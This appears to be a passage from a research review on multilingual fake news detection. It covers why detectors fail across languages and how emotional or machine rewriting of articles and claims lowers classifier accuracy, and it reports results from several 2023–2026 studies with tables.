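*PolyglotFakeFacts* would allow a cleaner comparison. It contains 4,912 fake and 5,294 real articles in 18 languages, each with an English translation. Researchers could run one detector on both versions of each article, with and without cues, and measure how much worse it performs on the translations. They would still have to use different outlets for training and testing, because the fake articles come from outlets that EUvsDisinfo has flagged.

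### Three ways to fail

A low score in a new language can come from bad cue labels, different writing habits, or a dataset with different topics and sources, and each cause needs a different remedy.

**Cue labels.** The training data for the 2023 persuasion competition has 26,663 paragraphs in six languages, but *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* notes that some techniques have no examples in some of the languages. A labeller can learn such a technique only from the other languages. If it misses half of the cases, the cue will seem rarer in both true and false texts, just as it would if writers in that language used it less. GPT-4o found twice as many emotional appeals in Arabic claims as in Polish ones, which could also reflect either labelling errors or a real difference. Native speakers could find out which by labelling a few hundred claims in each language. If a detector's performance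 recovers when human labels replace the automatic ones, labelling errors caused the drop.

To detect a difference in writing habits between languages, researchers need true and false texts in each language on the same subjects. Raw counts can mislead. For example, the corpus of narrative roles by Mahmoud and colleagues has about 1.3 labelled mentions of heroes, villains and innocents per 100 words in Hindi and 0.6 in English. Hindi journalism may cast more people in such roles, but the team also chose some of the Hindi articles from outlets with a known bias, which could explain the gap. If writing habits do differ but the odds ratios linking the cues to disinformation stay the same, the detector needs only a new cut-off.

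**Topics and sources.** These differences are large in EUvsDisinfo, where disinformation makes up 6% of the English articles and 92% of the Russian ones in Leite and colleagues' experiment. A rule that labels every Russian article disinformation and every English one reliable is right about 93% of the time in those two languages. In the formula for $b$, the difference between 6% and 92% amounts to 5.2, as much as four cues in the worked example. Leite and colleagues guard against this by computing macro F1 within each language, where the rule would score only about 0.48. Their simplest classifier, which counts words, scored 0.49 in both English and Russian, so it had learnt little more than which class was larger.

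Topics also differ between languages. The invasion of Ukraine accounts for 1.1% of the German disinformation, compared with an average of 12.5% in Russian, Spanish, Arabic and English. War disinformation relies on accusations of hypocrisy far more than other kinds do, so a detector could seem to fail on German rhetoric when the German data just contain fewer stories about the war.

In some datasets, a text's language almost determines its label. *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (2023) uses 18,229 newspaper texts from the first weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and labels each by its source alone. It treats the English-language outlets as high-quality news, while its Romanian texts come from websites that a monitoring site lists as containing fake news. A multilingual classifier can score well on such data just by recognising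 Romanian.

One remedy is to compare articles that tell the same story. *Narratives at Conflict* (2024), a study of how pro-Kremlin disinformation frames the news, pairs articles in different languages that appear in the same EUvsDisinfo report. The subject is nearly constant within each pair, so a difference in framing is more likely to come from the language, the intended audience or the outlet. However, all of these articles are disinformation, so the pairs cannot show whether framing separates false articles from true ones. The trustworthy sources cited in the same reports could supply the true articles, and Leite and colleagues plan to link them to the false claims they rebut. But many of the false articles are in Russian and many of the reliable ones are in English, so a large share of those pairs would probably differ in language as well as accuracy.

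## Tests on rewritten and machine-written text

A writer can change a text's style to avoid detection. The invented Greenmoor post could read: "Greenmoor Council has known for years that the town's water contains lead. It did not tell residents, and it dismissed Anna Holt, a nurse who did." The accusation is the same, but the loaded words, the insult and the demand to act are gone, so most of the persuasion and emotion labels no longer apply. An annotator could still label the council a conspirator, because that role depends on what the council is accused of doing. Narrative roles might therefore change less under rewriting than the other cues, though nobody seems to have tested this.

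### The same articles in four moods

In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite test articles to express joy, happiness, anger or sadness. (They are a different team from the Guo and colleagues who wrote the strategy briefing.) The articles came from PolitiFact (90), GossipCop (1,584) and LUN (1,500, mostly political), and half of each set was fake. Each rewrite kept the true-or-fake label of its original. The researchers checked a subset by hand and found that the rewrites generally kept the main claims.

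The tests covered four detectors. SheepDog, which Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) introduced in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, is a RoBERTa model trained on restyled copies of news articles. The new system adds explanations to SheepDog, which consist of background information that GPT-4o wrote from the original article. A gate controls how much of the explanation reaches the classifier. Two older detectors, ENDEF and ARG, also received the explanations. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the columns for rewritten text are averages over the four moods.

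| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten | LUN, original | LUN, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDEF | 88.9 | 77.2 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 77.7 | 75.1 |
| ARG | 85.6 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| SheepDog | 88.8 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 92.6 | 87.1 |
| SheepDog with explanations | 90.6 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 |

Every detector lost 11 to 14 points on PolitiFact. The losses were much smaller on GossipCop, perhaps because celebrity gossip is emotional to begin with.

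The explanations recovered almost none of the loss from rewriting. With them, the new system was 1.4 points ahead of SheepDog on the rewritten PolitiFact articles, compared with 1.8 points on the originals. Without the gate and a related training objective, the system scored 84.7 on the rewritten LUN articles, below SheepDog without explanations. Even the small gain may be overstated, because GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the original articles, and a detector in use might see only the rewritten version.

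SheepDog's score on PolitiFact fell by 4.6 points when articles were rewritten to express anger, 12.7 for joy and 17.1 for happiness. Anger may have had the smallest effect because false political articles are often angry already. Joy and happiness are nearly the same emotion, so the gap between them, about four articles, is a rough measure of the noise in such a small test.

### Do explicit cues make the fall worse?

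None of those four detectors uses explicit persuasion, emotion or role cues. The closest comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 restyle fake articles to resemble CNN or the *New York Times* and true ones to resemble the tabloids *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. The four pairings of outlets gave four test sets. They tested several detectors, including BERT alone and BERT with Zhang and colleagues' emotion features, taken from the article but not from comments. The table gives macro F1, with the restyled columns averaged over the four sets.

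| Dataset | BERT, original | With emotion features, original | BERT, restyled | With emotion features, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.850 | 0.878 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| GossipCop | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| LUN | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.616 | 0.617 |

When the articles were restyled, the detector with emotion features fell further than the one without them on all three datasets, by 13.6 points against 10.7 on PolitiFact. It fell further because the features had added between 0.6 and 2.8 points on the original articles but added nothing on the restyled ones. This follows from the argument about usable information when rewriting removes the difference in tone between true and false texts.

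The evidence is thin because it covers only one set of emotion features on one older encoder. No published experiment seems to make the same comparison for persuasion strategies or narrative roles. Luo and colleagues tested ExTax only on articles and posts in their original wording.

Rewriting can also make a cue harder for a program to label. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had four language models rewrite persuasive passages by human authors, then asked four models to tell persuasive texts from others. In English, plain paraphrasing lowered F1 by less than 1% on average. Making the persuasion subtler lowered F1 by 20%, and intensifying the persuasion raised F1 by 5%. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Machine-written persuasion is therefore hard to label when it is deliberately subtle, not simply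 because a machine wrote it. Missed labels matter for a system like PCoT, which did badly on texts where its models found no persuasion.

### True reports in an emotional tone

Rewriting can also make a detector flag honest reporting. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, without training it on the task, on the PolitiFact and GossipCop test articles in their original wording and in positive, negative and neutral versions. Their counts of changed verdicts show how many articles the model called fake in each version.

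| Version | PolitiFact: true articles flagged (of 45) | PolitiFact: fakes caught (of 45) | GossipCop: true articles flagged (of 792) | GossipCop: fakes caught (of 792) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 22 | 159 | 267 |
| Positive | 12 | 25 | 401 | 438 |
| Negative | 13 | 30 | 431 | 505 |
| Neutral | 5 | 16 | 162 | 201 |

On GossipCop, a negative tone raised the share of true articles wrongly flagged from 20% to 54%. It also raised the share of fakes caught from 34% to 64%. Much of the effect is therefore a general tendency to classify emotional text as fake. A cheerful tone had a similar effect. More fakes went undetected when the wording was neutral.

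Rewriting may have made some of the flagged articles untrue. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with their originals and found changed facts in none of the ten neutral ones but in three of the ten negative ones, mostly because quotations had been altered. Studies such as Guo and colleagues', which reuse the originals' labels, may mislabel some articles for the same reason.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, looked at how confident language models are when they make such mistakes. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on the restyled articles from Wu and colleagues. On the most damaging LUN set, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37%, worse than a coin toss, while its average confidence stayed near 95%. Skipping texts on which a detector is unsure helped on ordinary datasets but would miss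 these errors.

The two studies had different results for neutral rewrites. Singh and colleagues found that sober versions reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas sensational and emotional ones cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original value. In Tahmasebi and colleagues' test, neutral wording gave the lowest F1 on both datasets. Differences in the rewriting procedures or the articles could explain the disagreement. Both studies are consistent with emotional wording making a text look fake to a language model. Singh and colleagues add that unusual text might reduce performance on any task, and that they have not run a control, such as sorting the same articles by topic, to check this.

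In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) reworded short claims using 15 of the 23 persuasion techniques. They then tested a RoBERTa model that judges claims, with and without the relevant Wikipedia evidence. Providing evidence reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The table shows how often rewording reversed a correct verdict, averaged over the techniques.

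| Dataset and input | False claims now judged true | True claims now judged false |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 31% | 22% |
| FEVER, with evidence | 7% | 39% |
| FEVEROUS, claim only | 32% | 30% |
| FEVEROUS, with evidence | 4% | 45% |

When given evidence, the model rarely accepted persuasive false claims but often rejected persuasive true ones, possibly because the evidence supported the plain facts but not the rhetoric around them. Gemini's belief in true claims was similarly lower after the briefing that listed strategies without a reminder.

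Vague wording got 38% of false claims past the model on FEVER even when the model had evidence, compared with 4% for loaded language and 2% for name calling. The techniques that are easiest to label therefore do little to hide false claims, while vagueness removes the details that a fact-checker would look up. When the researchers picked the most damaging version of each claim, accuracy on FEVER with evidence fell from 94% to 16%.

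### When a machine wrote the text

A detector may react to signs of machine writing instead of to falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained detectors on GossipCop articles written by people plus fake articles written by ChatGPT. RoBERTa-large caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fake articles but only 78% of the human-written ones. It classified 81% of true articles written by people as true, but only 24% of true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Such a detector could also flag true articles that a newsroom has edited with a language model.

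The detector's better results on machine-written fakes are partly a dataset artefact. Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the detector could learn to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood. This can't fully explain the results, because *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that detectors trained only on human-written news also catch machine-written fakes more easily than human ones. Detectors trained only on machine-written fakes transfer less well to fakes written by people.

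Explicit features did not prevent this bias. Su and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on counts of features such as quotations, biased words, and positive and negative terms. It caught 96% of the machine-written fakes and 47% of the human-written ones. That 49-point gap is wider than the largest gap, 42 points, among the ten fine-tuned language models they tested on the same data.

Paraphrasing without a prescribed tone lowers detectors' scores less. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested 17 detectors on COVID-19 news before and after three models paraphrased it. Every detector scored lower on every paraphrased version, but BERT's F1 fell only from 0.930 to between 0.877 and 0.922. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on LIAR, which grades politicians' statements on six levels of truth, but detectors scored only about 0.15 to 0.27 on that dataset,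 so their scores had little room to fall. Das and Dodge also found that some paraphrases changed the sentiment but were still scored as almost identical in meaning by an automatic similarity measure, so such a measure is a weak check on whether a rewrite kept the original tone.

### Training on rewritten examples

SheepDog trains on three versions of each article: the original, a sober rewrite and a sensational one. The training objective penalises the model when its verdicts on the three differ. This table compares SheepDog's macro F1 with that of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. The restyled articles imitate CNN and the *National Enquirer*.

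| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | SheepDog, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.762 | 0.810 |
| GossipCop | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.710 | 0.745 |
| LUN | 0.821 | 0.930 | 0.525 | 0.856 |

The extra training did not lower scores on ordinary text, and it raised the score on LUN by 11 points. Wu and colleagues attribute that gain to LUN's test articles coming from websites that are not in the training data, although they also describe the split as random. Without the rewritten copies, SheepDog scored 0.533 on the restyled LUN articles, so nearly all of the improvement came from the copies.

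The protection is weaker against other kinds of rewriting. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made true PolitiFact articles negative and fake ones positive, SheepDog's F1 fell from 0.899 to 0.784, while RoBERTa's fell further, from 0.813 to 0.598. But on neutral versions of the GossipCop articles, SheepDog flagged 93% of the true ones as fake. The untrained Llama model made the opposite error and missed most neutral fakes. SheepDog's failure is hard to explain, because its training already included sober rewrites of both true and false articles.

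*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to generate new styles over ten rounds of training, instead of relying on a fixed set. The detector trains on the styles that confuse it most. This raised the AUC on restyled PolitiFact articles from 0.855 to 0.940, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog. On the original articles, the AUC rose from 0.936 to 0.946. When Gemini Pro did the restyling instead of GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.912, so some of the protection was specific to GPT-3.5's writing.

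Tahmasebi and colleagues' system, AdSent, removes tone by training a Llama model on neutral versions of the articles and neutralising each new article before classifying it. On PolitiFact it scored 0.899 on the original articles, the same as SheepDog, and 0.878 on neutral ones, compared with SheepDog's 0.830. They did not train the same Llama model on ordinary articles, so it is unknown how much discarding tone lowers the score. The drop could be considerable if tone carries real information.

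Su and colleagues added true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT to the training data. RoBERTa-large then correctly classified 91% of such articles as true, up from 24%, and caught 84% of human-written fakes, up from 78%. Their before-and-after comparison does not include true articles by human writers. For the logistic regression, they instead kept only the features that did not differ between human-written and machine-written fakes. The model then caught 54% of human-written fakes, up from 47%, but correctly classified 72% of true human-written articles, down from 77%.
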